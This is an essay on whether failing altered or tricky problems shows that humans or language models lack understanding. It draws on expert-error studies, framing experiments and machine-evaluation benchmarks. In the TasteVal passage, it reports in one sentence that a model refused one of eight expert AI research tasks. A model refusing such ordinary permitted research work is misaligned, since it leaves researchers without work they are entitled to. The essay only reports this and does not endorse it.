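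A task can steer attention in the same way. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set of scans included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed the gorilla, and more than half of them had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too.

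Missing the gorilla is a poor example of an expert failing at the job, because the gorilla had nothing to do with finding nodules, which the radiologists did much better than the untrained group. Missing it may sometimes even be a side effect of skill. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a large gorilla in a fingerprint by making some ridges look thicker. Only 2 of 20 fingerprint analysts noticed it, compared with 9 of 20 novices. The difference in noticing was significant only when Robson and Tangen counted people who mentioned the gorilla in answer to follow-up questions. Analysts learn to ignore ridge thickness because it changes with the pressure of the finger. Across the whole experiment, which included a version with a small gorilla, analysts judged 93 percent of the fingerprint pairs correctly and novices 69 percent.

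Other studies have tested whether doctors notice abnormalities they ought to report. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), describes a study in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. One scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66 percent missed the mass and 30 percent missed the lymph nodes. If two-thirds of qualified radiologists miss an abnormality, then missing it can raise the odds that a reader doesn't understand scans by a factor of at most 1.5.

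The review also mentions a study that nearly removes the obstacle. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two others, who knew which kind of lesion to look for, found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. Trained readers could evidently see the lesions, so most of the misses came from where the first group directed their attention. Knowing what to look for may also have made the two readers more willing to report doubtful spots.

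The chess finding that better experts are less easily trapped doesn't clearly extend to this kind of failure. Years of experience did not predict which radiologists would notice the breast mass. In a simulated traffic stop, about 33 percent of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58 percent of trainees. Hults and colleagues consider the evidence on expertise mixed, and many of the studies are too small to settle the question.

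### Routine and adaptive expertise

In a 1989 study, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play an altered version of bridge against a computer. Some changes affected only the game's appearance, while others affected its structure, such as which player leads the next round. According to Bilalić and colleagues, novices had more trouble with the changes in appearance and experts with the structural ones. The experts still played the altered game better than the novices.

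Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. The objection is fair if the question is whether expertise makes people inflexible in their own field. It matters less for the robustness premise, because the experts presumably understood the new rule as soon as they read it, but their habits did not immediately change.

Other evidence that expertise makes people worse than novices is weaker. In 1995 Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than other people at judging the water surface in a tilted container. A more carefully controlled replication in 1997 found the opposite.

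The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki suggested in 1986 that there are two kinds of expertise. Routine experts are fast and accurate on familiar problems but may not know why their methods work. Adaptive experts understand their methods well enough to modify them or invent new ones when conditions change. A routine expert in cooking can follow a recipe, while an adaptive expert can also work out a substitute for a missing ingredient. Hatano and Inagaki thought that people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varied and they were free to experiment.

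One could use this distinction to defend the robustness premise by saying that only adaptive experts really understand their subject. But this defence is circular if we identify adaptive experts by how well they cope with changed problems.

The chess results also make it hard to sort people into routine and adaptive experts. The Candidate Masters looked like routine experts on the harder positions, but in an easier fifth position they all found the best move despite a familiar alternative, as adaptive experts would.

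### A lost advantage or a collapse

Critics who cite a machine's failure usually mean that it gave a wrong answer. Most of the experts in these studies failed in a less serious way. The players who missed the three-move checkmate still found a forced win in five moves, which would have earned the same point in a real game and full marks on a test of whether they could win.

They also recovered when the familiar solution stopped working, though it took them longer. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that players who had seen the original position took 78 seconds to find the shorter mate once the familiar one was blocked, while equally strong players who had not seen it took 37 seconds. By contrast, most of Luchins's participants, who had practiced on only five problems, never found the solution.

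Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when the familiar move is a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided the move and gradually shifted their gaze away from it. Chess experts seem most likely to stick with a familiar move when it leads to a good result, because they then see no reason to keep looking.

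The expert studies therefore support treating human and machine failures alike only in some cases. They give good reason not to fault a language model for a clumsy proof or a program that works but is needlessly long. They don't show that people who understand a subject often give plainly bad answers in it, as a model does when it recommends walking to the car wash. The radiologists come closest to that kind of failure, since overlooking a breast mass could be fatal for the patient and nothing in the task would have alerted them to the mistake.

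Models can recover too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered the car wash question correctly once Jo had told it to state the task first, much as radiologists found more lesions once they knew what to look for. But the Claude model that failed at the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi did not recover even when it had the procedure. None of the expert studies found a similar collapse, but none required an expert to make 255 correct moves in a row, as the eight-disc puzzle does.

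Bilalić and colleagues picked positions that would tempt experts, just as critics of language models pick questions that models get wrong. The study's failure rates therefore show how strong the effect can be, but not how often a master misses a better move in ordinary play. Researchers can also search for a program's weaknesses through millions of games, which is how they found that a superhuman Go program was vulnerable to a simple plan, but they can't test a grandmaster this way.

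### Experts and models on new research problems

None of these experiments included a machine. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared experts with language models on eight AI research tasks, covering topics such as choosing training data and making models resist harmful requests. They wrote the tasks from scratch and have kept them secret, so neither the experts nor the models could look up a solution.

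The person or model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes the code and runs it on a single powerful chip. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on the chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, without using AI to design or interpret experiments. The expert baseline for a task is the best of these attempts.

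The main measure compares how much computing the expert baseline and a model need to reach the same result. If the best expert needed 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its score hardly changed when Jaffe and Sherburn compared everyone on the other seven.

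Jaffe and Sherburn averaged a model's six runs on each task but used only the best human attempt, so this baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert would be. That makes the model's lead more impressive, but the baseline is a poor guide to how often people who understand the field do badly.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models succeed only on problems close to their training examples, although models can learn from a lot of published writing on AI research. TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth working on, and it deliberately leaves out coding. Its tasks also give quick feedback, whereas many research projects take months to show whether an idea was good.

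TasteVal's main limitation for judging brittleness is that its tasks have no familiar counterparts. It shows that Opus 5.5 outperformed the best experts on new problems, but not how much the performance of either dropped from familiar problems to new ones. Bilalić and colleagues could measure how much a distracting solution hurt their players' performance because they also had a version of each position without it.

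## Does understanding predict robustness in people?

Experts sometimes miss solutions they are able to find, but we can't tell from this whether they would miss more if they understood less. If understanding made no difference to how well people handle altered problems, failing at them would not be evidence of how well anyone understands. If it made a large difference, the robustness premise would be a good approximation despite its exceptions.

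Some writers hold a strong form of the premise. Studdiford and Lupyan cite a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn for the idea that someone who understands that turning around from north leaves you facing south should also understand that turning around from south leaves you facing north. To test a claim like this, researchers have to measure people's understanding separately from how well they cope with the change.

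### Measuring understanding separately

Suppose a teacher says that a pupil failed an altered fractions problem because he doesn't understand fractions. When a colleague asks how she knows, she points to the failed problem. She may be right, but so far her explanation is circular, because her only evidence for it is the failure it is meant to explain.

Likewise, if a critic defines understanding as robust performance, saying that a brittle language model lacks understanding only repeats that it is brittle. It doesn't follow that the system has no model of the world or was only reciting. Those conclusions rely on the ordinary sense of "understanding", and in that sense the system might understand.

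Measuring understanding with explanations, sorting tasks and what-if questions avoids the circularity, and philosophers have argued that the abilities these test are close to understanding itself. James Woodward argued in 2003 that a good causal explanation lets you say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who understands why a weight stretches a spring can say how a heavier weight or a stiffer spring would change the stretch.

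Alison Hills similarly distinguishes understanding from being well informed. If a mother tells her child that the fuse blew because too many appliances were on, the child knows why it blew but may have no idea whether unplugging the kettle would have helped. On Hills's account, someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, put the explanation in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons. They can also do this for a similar but not identical case.

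That last ability reintroduces some circularity. If coping with similar cases is part of what understanding means, then people who understand will cope with at least some of them by definition. What-if questions have the same problem, because each one describes an altered case.

The solution is to measure understanding with one kind of change and robustness with another. A researcher could ask how many books the librarian would have had with one shelf empty, then test whether adding a remark about torn covers leads the people who answered correctly to answer wrongly. The definition doesn't guarantee that they will ignore the torn covers, so the test could show that the premise is wrong.

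People's own judgment of how well they understand something is not a good enough measure. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked graduate students at Yale to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After trying to write out step by step how some of the devices worked, the students rated themselves roughly a point lower. Further studies found much less overconfidence about facts, such as the capitals of countries, and about procedures, such as how to bake a cake. People seem especially likely to overestimate their grasp of how things work, which is the kind of knowledge the robustness premise is about. Some people who appear to understand a subject and still fail may therefore never have understood it.

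### Darts and air guns

The classic evidence that understanding predicts robustness is a 1908 experiment by the psychologist Charles Judd, retold in *Refraction of light in water* (Glessmer, 2016). Children threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target appears shifted by an amount that depends on its depth. All the children practiced, but half also learned about refraction. Both groups hit the target equally well at the practice depth. When Judd changed the depth, the children who had learned about refraction did much better.

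This is what the premise predicts. Knowing the theory made no visible difference until the problem changed, and then the children could use it to work out what to adjust. Judd chose which children learned the theory, so the difference is less likely to merely reflect which children were brighter. But his report is well known for its lack of numbers, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment in 1941 with 90 boys, who shot air guns at an underwater target. They counted how many shots each boy needed to hit it reliably. After the depth changed, boys who knew no theory needed about six shots on average. Boys who had read a short explanation of refraction needed about five and a half, and boys whose explanation also covered the effect of depth needed a little over four and a half.

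The boys who knew the theory therefore had a real but modest advantage, needing between a tenth and a quarter fewer shots. They had also been slightly faster at the original depth, so not all of this advantage came from coping better with change. Even the boys who knew no theory needed fewer shots after the depth changed than they had the first time, because practice carried over too.

### Seeing what problems have in common

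In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates, who had taken one semester of mechanics, tended to group problems that looked alike, such as those involving a slope. The PhD students grouped problems that called for the same principle, such as conservation of energy, even if one was about a slope and the other about a spring.

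People who see problems this way should be hard to fool with a surface change, since they don't rely on the surface. But Chi and her colleagues measured how people sorted the problems, not how well they handled altered ones. In 1989, Pamela Hardiman and colleagues provided part of the missing evidence when they found that beginners who paid more attention to principles also tended to be better at solving problems.

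Gick and Holyoak tested the link more directly in 1983, in a follow-up to their fortress and tumor experiment. This time people read two stories in which small forces converge on a target, and described how the stories were alike. The researchers graded each description by how well it captured the shared idea, then posed the tumor problem without mentioning the stories. About nine in ten of the people who wrote a good description solved it, compared with three or four in ten of those who wrote a middling or poor one.

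That is a large difference, and understanding was measured before people saw the new problem. It doesn't prove that understanding caused the success, because cleverer or more careful people may be better at both describing stories and solving problems. Gick and Holyoak also gave people a single story along with the principle stated in words. The statement did not help them solve the tumor problem, although it did help people who had two stories to compare. So people can read the right principle and still be unable to use it, which is also Hills's point about the child and the fuse.

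In experiments from 1988, Laura Novick compared students with high scores on the math part of the SAT, a college admissions test, to students with more ordinary scores. After working through one problem, the high scorers were more likely to use its method on another that had the same mathematical structure but a different story. When an earlier problem only looked like the new one, both groups wrongly applied its method, but the high scorers gave it up sooner.

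The result fits the premise but supports it less than it appears to. A high SAT score mostly shows that a student can solve problems they haven't seen before, so Novick's finding is partly circular.

### Better wheels without better theories

People can also improve at a task without understanding it better. Maxime Derex and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-meter track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight, and participants tried to place the weights so that it reached the bottom as fast as possible. Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and a well-placed center of mass gives it a better start.

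The researchers arranged 70 students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. The wheels' average speed rose from about 124 meters an hour at the start of the chains to 146 at the end, when the fastest possible was about 154. After finishing, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The average score was 4.6 for students at the start of the chains and 4.5 for those at the end.

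Another 70 students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 who inherited a theory, only six got one covering both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other one worse, apparently because they stopped trying designs that would have revealed it. For example, a student who thinks that only the distance from the axle matters will keep building balanced wheels, and so won't learn how an unbalanced one behaves.

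The wheel experiment undermines the inference from good performance to understanding, because it found people who performed well without understanding. It is limited as evidence against the robustness premise, which makes no claim about such people. The track also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment never tested how people handle a changed task. It does show that a partial theory can narrow what a person tries, so that knowing more about one part of a system leaves them knowing less about another.

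### Knowing the rule and breaking it

A counterexample to the premise needs people who understand something and fail at it anyway. Gary Lupyan's *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) describes errors people make in classifying even numbers, triangles and grandmothers. Some people thought 798 was odd, and some said that triangles with three unequal sides weren't triangles. People made such errors with and without time pressure, at different levels of education, and even when they could fully define a triangle or an even number.

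The study had 13 variations and 1,117 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Will Have to Figure Out Which Triangles Are the ‘Trianglest’*. Most answers were correct, but a sizable minority of people made these mistakes. Lupyan accounted for inattention and misreading, and when he asked people about their errors, only one admitted to slipping up. Other participants said some numbers are more even than others.

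UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013) describes an experiment in which people read about a contest that was open only to grandmothers and gave every entrant the same chance of winning. They still tended to think a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild.

Lupyan's explanation is that people never completely separate a rule from the examples they apply it to. The digits 7 and 9 make 798 resemble odd numbers, so people sometimes mistake it for one. *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account* tested a related idea by timing people as they judged numbers odd or even. Judgment times depended on features irrelevant to the rule. For example, people were slower with odd numbers that were prime or divisible by 5. But the simplest version of the idea, that being easy to divide makes a number seem less odd, can't be right, because people would then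 have been fastest with the primes.

A defender of the premise could fairly say of the 798 example that people can know only the last digit matters without understanding why. Ten is even, so all the tens and hundreds in a number add up to something even, and only the last digit can make the total odd. Many people who know the rule could not explain this, and nobody seems to have tested whether those who can explain it make fewer mistakes. The triangles are a better counterexample because there is nothing to understand beyond the definition. Someone who can say that a triangle is a figure with three straight sides, and still rejects one, has broken a rule that they fully grasp.

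Mathematicians provide an even clearer case. Gros, Sander and Thibaut (2019) wrote word problems that can be solved with a single subtraction, such as 14 – 2 = 12, but that bring everyday knowledge to mind. Suppose a girl has 14 pets, some cats and the rest dogs. A boy has the same number of dogs but two fewer cats. How many pets does he have? The answer is 12, but many people feel they first need to know how many cats the girl has, which isn't given.

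About half the time, university-educated adults wrongly said that problems of this kind had no solution, and mathematicians made the same mistake about a quarter of the time. When the same subtraction was about the heights of two characters standing on a table, the mathematicians were wrong only about one time in twenty. These mathematicians understand subtraction by any measure, and the two sets of problems differ only in their story.

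### Physicians choosing a treatment

Professional training doesn't reliably protect people from being swayed by wording either. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery carries a higher risk of immediate death than radiation but gives better odds of surviving for five years. Some participants read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would have died.

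Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18 percent of people preferred radiation to surgery when they read about survival, and 44 percent did when they read about the same outcomes as deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. The share of physicians choosing surgery fell from 84 percent when they read about survival to 50 percent when they read about deaths.

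The physicians presumably knew that if 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, 10 die. But they may have misread some of the other numbers. In the version about deaths, 10 patients die during surgery, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of five years. The 66 includes everyone who died earlier. A reader who takes each number as new deaths and adds them up gets 108 deaths among 100 surgery patients, compared with 101 for radiation, so surgery looks worse over five years even though it is better.

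Macchi and Zulato (2021) found in *Numbers do not add up!* that people do read it this way. They first repeated the original experiment with 150 students in Milan, a third of them studying medicine and a third statistics. Overall, 81 percent chose surgery when the outcomes were described in terms of survival, and 20 percent when they were described in terms of deaths. The shift was significant in each group.

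They then changed the version about deaths to say that 10 patients die during surgery, "22 more" by the end of the first year and "34 more" by the end of five years. With this wording, 71 percent of a new group of students chose surgery, almost the same as the 73 percent who chose it in a matching survival version. In a third study, more than half of the people who saw the original numbers said the numbers didn't add up, compared with about one in nine of those who saw clearer ones.

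This is good evidence that much of the famous effect comes from a confusing table, which is an auxiliary factor. Macchi and Zulato didn't test the clearer wording on physicians, who may be better at reading such tables. But if physicians were misreading the table, their knowledge of the subject still didn't protect them from an unhelpful description of it.

### Philosophers and the disease problem

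Philosophers should be hard to mislead by rewording a problem, since their work involves checking whether different descriptions mean the same thing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant saw two problems modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One of the two described people being saved, and the other described people dying.

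On the first problem they saw, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32 percent when they were described as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. The effect was slightly larger among philosophers, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance, and the study was big enough to have detected a fairly small difference.

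Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for what might reduce the effect. They told half of the participants to consider how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case", and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long, but the wording influenced them just as much. Philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects were no less affected, and neither were the 13 percent (about 65 people) who claimed expertise on them. With so few people in that last group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit of expertise. Some of them may also have been less expert than they thought, since people overrate their own understanding.

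The participants' second answers cast doubt on the defence that "200 people will be saved" means "at least 200". If the wording justified the choice, it should have influenced answers to the second problem as much as answers to the first. Instead, the second answers moved toward the choice that the first description had encouraged. Philosophers who know the disease problem would also know that its numbers are meant to be exact.

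The order of problems mattered in ethics as well. Participants judged whether it is wrong to save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it kills one person, or by pushing one person into its path. Some saw a version with a trapdoor instead of a push. Philosophy professors who specialize in ethics had presumably thought about such cases for years, yet 26 percent of them rated the two acts as equally bad or good when they saw the diverted boxcar first, and 56 percent did when they saw it second.

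Other studies that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite had similar results. Intelligence analysts were more affected by the disease problem's wording than college students, and a 40-hour course in formal logic did not help undergraduates with Wason's card problem. But philosophers in another study did better than others on short mathematics problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Their training, or whatever drew them to philosophy, seems to help them avoid some errors but not others.

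These experiments may be weak evidence about robustness, because no answer to the disease problem is wrong and nobody saw the same case described both ways. A philosopher who saw both versions would surely notice that they are equivalent. But a language model also usually sees one version at a time, and critics still fault it for answering two versions differently in separate conversations.

### What remains of the premise

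These results bear differently on three claims that are easy to confuse. The result about mathematicians and pets refutes the strongest claim, that understanding guarantees robustness. If that claim were true, a single failure would prove that a machine doesn't understand.

The converse claim, that robustness requires understanding, is also false, at least for narrow tasks. A pocket calculator handles any change of numbers without understanding arithmetic. If the claim were true, we could infer that a machine understands from its success on altered problems, which would help the machine's defenders more than its critics.

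The claim that survives is a statistical one: people who understand better tend to be more robust, by an amount that depends on the change. Several of the studies give figures for people with more and less understanding, so we can estimate the likelihood ratio itself and not just its cap:

| Change | Failures with less understanding | Failures with more understanding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problem with the same structure as two earlier stories | about 70% (poor description of the stories) | about 9% (good description) | about 8 |
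| Subtraction about pets instead of heights | about 53% (educated adults) | about 24% (mathematicians) | about 2 |
| Deaths instead of lives saved | 40-point shift (other academics) | 47-point shift (philosophers) | about 1 |

These figures are rough. The first comes from small groups, and the last compares how far answers shifted, since no individual answer was wrong. All of them compare people who understand more with people who understand less. People who understand nothing would probably fail more often, so comparing against them could give higher ratios, though no higher than about 11 for the first row and 4 for the second.

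Even so, the differences between the rows are too large to ignore. If we started from even odds that a person was in the group that understood less, a failure of the first kind would raise that probability to about 89 percent, while a failure of the last kind would leave it at 50 percent.

A plausible explanation for the pattern is that understanding helps when a change affects something the understanding covers. Judd changed the depth, which matters in the theory of refraction, so children who knew the theory knew what to do. Likewise, people who grasp why the general's plan works are better placed to solve the tumor problem. But describing outcomes as deaths affects people's preferences without changing anything that a better understanding of the case would help them adjust for. The pet problems fall in between, because mathematical training helps people to see past the story but doesn't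 stop them from thinking about cats and dogs. Half a dozen studies can't establish this rule, but it fits them better than the idea that understanding protects against changes in general.

If the same holds for machines, critics should look for failures to adjust when something relevant changes. If a model can aim at a target under 30 centimeters of water but makes the same correction at 10, that is real evidence that it doesn't understand refraction. If a model's choice of treatment depends on whether the question mentions deaths or survivors, that fault could harm patients, but it is just as common in people who understand the statistics as in people who don't.

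The car wash question is harder to classify because the distance to the car wash is a distraction, like the cats and dogs, but the answer also depends on a fact about washing cars. Almost every adult knows that fact, so human data can supply the cap but not a comparison group of people who lack the understanding.

Applying any of these ratios to a machine also assumes that explanation and performance go together in machines as they do in people, which may not be true. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested defined concepts almost perfectly but often misapplied them, so a good explanation from a model may predict less about performance than a good explanation from a student.

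Researchers can check this by collecting answers and explanations from the same solver. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) did so with puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule and produce a new grid that follows it. When people produced the right grid and stated a rule clear enough to classify, 91 percent of their rules were the ones the puzzle's designer intended, 4 percent were unintended but also worked, and 5 percent were wrong. In three sets of results for AI models, 56 to 60 percent of the rules were intended, and 19 to 36 percent were unintended but worked.

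A rule that works by accident is likely to fail when the puzzle changes, so this comparison gives a better reason to expect the models to be brittle than a list of wrong answers would. But the human figures cover only correct grids, because the original experiment didn't record people's rules when they got the grid wrong. We therefore can't tell from these figures how often people find the right rule but still produce the wrong grid, which we would need to know to test the robustness premise.

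## Do machine errors follow a different pattern?

A critic can accept that people who understand a subject often fail altered problems and still defend the comparative form of the brittleness argument by comparing which problems people and models fail. Suppose a person and a model each get 20 percent of a set of problems wrong, but the person misses the hard ones and the model misses some that no competent person would miss. The critic concludes from this difference that only the person understands, even though their scores are equal.

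This argument replaces an average failure rate with the rate for a single question. If people who understand fail 20 percent of the questions overall, a typical failure can multiply the odds against understanding by at most 5. But if only one such person in 200 fails a particular question, failing it could multiply the odds by as much as 200. The critic needs evidence that machines fail different questions than people do, and a reason to think that a machine that understood would fail the same questions as people.

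### Counting shared errors

In 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of how far two solvers fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They call it error consistency. Two solvers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

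Error consistency, written as the Greek letter kappa, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the solvers actually fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two solvers each get 80 of 100 problems right, by chance they should both succeed on 64 and both fail on 4, so their expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 76 problems, they share 8 failures instead of 4, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. A kappa of 0 means their failures overlap no more than chance predicts, 1 means they fail on exactly the same problems, and a negative value means each succeeds where the other fails more often than chance predicts.

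A high kappa doesn't prove that two solvers use the same method. The sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort always produce the same list, but in different ways. A low kappa can also mislead, because solvers with unequal accuracies can't reach 1. If one solver gets 80 percent right and the other 20 percent, kappa is at most 0.12, even if the weaker solver fails every problem that the stronger one fails.

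### People and networks looking at pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 networks that label pictures. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Ten people took part in each test except the one with ordinary photographs, which had two.

| Pictures | Kappa between two people | Kappa between two networks |
|---|---|---|
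| Ordinary photographs | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Silhouettes | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Line drawings | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| One object's shape with another's texture | 0.33 | 0.62 |

Kappa between a person and a network was close to zero for the line drawings and the mixed pictures. It was higher for silhouettes, where the more accurate networks also made more humanlike errors. Otherwise, a network from 2012 matched people's errors as well as much newer ones did. Geirhos and his coauthors concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies.

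That is probably right, though unequal accuracy explains some of the gap. People averaged 75 percent on the silhouettes and the networks averaged 54 percent, a difference that alone caps kappa at about 0.56. The cap is probably much lower for the mixed pictures, where the right answer is the shape but networks of this kind tend to classify by texture. People and networks were about equally accurate on the ordinary photographs, so the cap matters little there.

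More recent work suggests that the overlap depends on how hard the pictures are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used existing data on blurred, faded and otherwise distorted pictures, and grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. They also measured how often two solvers who both failed gave the same wrong answer.

With mild distortions, several networks came close to people on this second measure. A slightly distorted picture often looks like one particular wrong object, which can mislead both people and networks. With severe distortions, convolutional networks, the older type, diverged badly from people, and their kappa fell almost to zero under blur and one kind of noise. Networks trained on both pictures and text resembled people most consistently, but people still generally resembled each other more than networks resembled them.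 At the most extreme distortions, people were guessing and hardly agreed with each other.

So machines don't share a single pattern of error to compare with the human one. Their pattern can also overlap heavily with people's. Gemma's difficulties with everyday scenes closely followed those of people, although that comparison used groups of questions rather than single items.

### Defining a concept and misusing it

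The theory of potemkin understanding explains why an unhuman pattern of errors would matter for exams. Exams for people can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues infer that such an exam is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand in the same ways that people do.

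In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme. The gap between defining concepts and using them varied considerably between models. When asked to produce examples of concepts they had defined, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23 percent of the time and Qwen2-VL 62 percent.

A model might have a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, as the person with the odd haiku does. To check, the researchers had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that guessing would produce. Two reasoning models contradicted themselves far less often, DeepSeek-R1 2 percent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 percent.

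In a further test, models wrote new questions related to one they had got right, answered them, and graded the answers. o3-mini's grades were off about a third of the time and GPT-4o's slightly less than a quarter, which reverses their order from the earlier test. The two tests used different material, but a model whose ideas were thoroughly incoherent should do badly on both. Mancoridis and colleagues call the second result a lower bound on misunderstanding, which is true only if every inconsistency reflects a misunderstanding rather than a slip.

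People sometimes define a concept correctly but fail to apply the definition. Some participants in Lupyan's experiments defined a triangle correctly and then judged that some triangles were not triangles. In 1989 Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus found that many students who gave the textbook definition of a mathematical function did not use it when deciding whether something was a function. Both findings support the objection that a correct definition is a weak test of understanding even in people.

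The study had no human group, so nobody knows how large the human gap would be on these 32 concepts, though it would surely not be zero. For the psychological concepts, the models judged whether posts from a Reddit forum, where people ask if they are overreacting, showed a particular bias. Experts supplied the right answers, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would sometimes disagree with an expert about whether a post shows it. The human gap is probably smaller for rhyme, since most adults who can explain a rhyme scheme can also follow it.

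The argument about exams also applies to wrong answers, though critics of language models rarely mention this. A teacher can usually tell why a student can't apply a definition, because the teacher has seen many students make that mistake. If models misunderstand in unfamiliar ways, this experience is a poor guide to a model's wrong answers as well as to its right ones. A critic who dismisses a model's exam passes because models aren't like students can't then interpret its failures as if they were a student's.

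### Hard for people, hard for models

Machine errors follow human difficulty to some extent. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that questions people find easy were generally also easier for several families of language models, including OpenAI's models up to GPT-4. The questions covered topics such as addition, anagrams, geography and science. But the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including the lowest. Larger and more heavily trained models also gave plausible wrong answers in many cases where earlier ones had avoided the question.

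Quiz questions show a similar pattern. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open models 8,640 French questions written for human players. The models averaged 60 percent on beginner questions, 52 percent on intermediate ones and 48 percent on expert ones. But some individual results look strange. All 30 models knew the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only 4 knew what is on the pin that Katniss gets from a merchant in *The Hunger Games*.

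The researchers then gave five French speakers questions from the six topics that were easiest for the models and the six that were hardest. On the hardest topics, people's scores declined gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' scores at every level stayed close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that the human scale of difficulty doesn't apply to models on topics the models don't know.

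Two features of the comparison may exaggerate the difference. The models were tested on their worst topics, which guaranteed low scores, while the human players' topics were not selected that way. The human figures are also averages of five people who know different amounts, and such an average can decline smoothly even if no single person's scores do. Someone who has never heard of *The Hunger Games*, for example, would guess at both the beginner and the expert questions. The study is a self-described pilot, and it tests knowledge of facts more than understanding.

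### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The critic's strongest evidence should come from questions that are easy for everyone except machines. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November, collects 544 of them. In one, the reader sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, the reader has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions are grouped into sets of four close variants.

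The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. But they averaged only 85.8 percent when a family of questions counted only if the model succeeded consistently across it. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score on this measure, 92.4 percent, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, 73 percent of the wrong answers were to questions about what is in a picture, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions.

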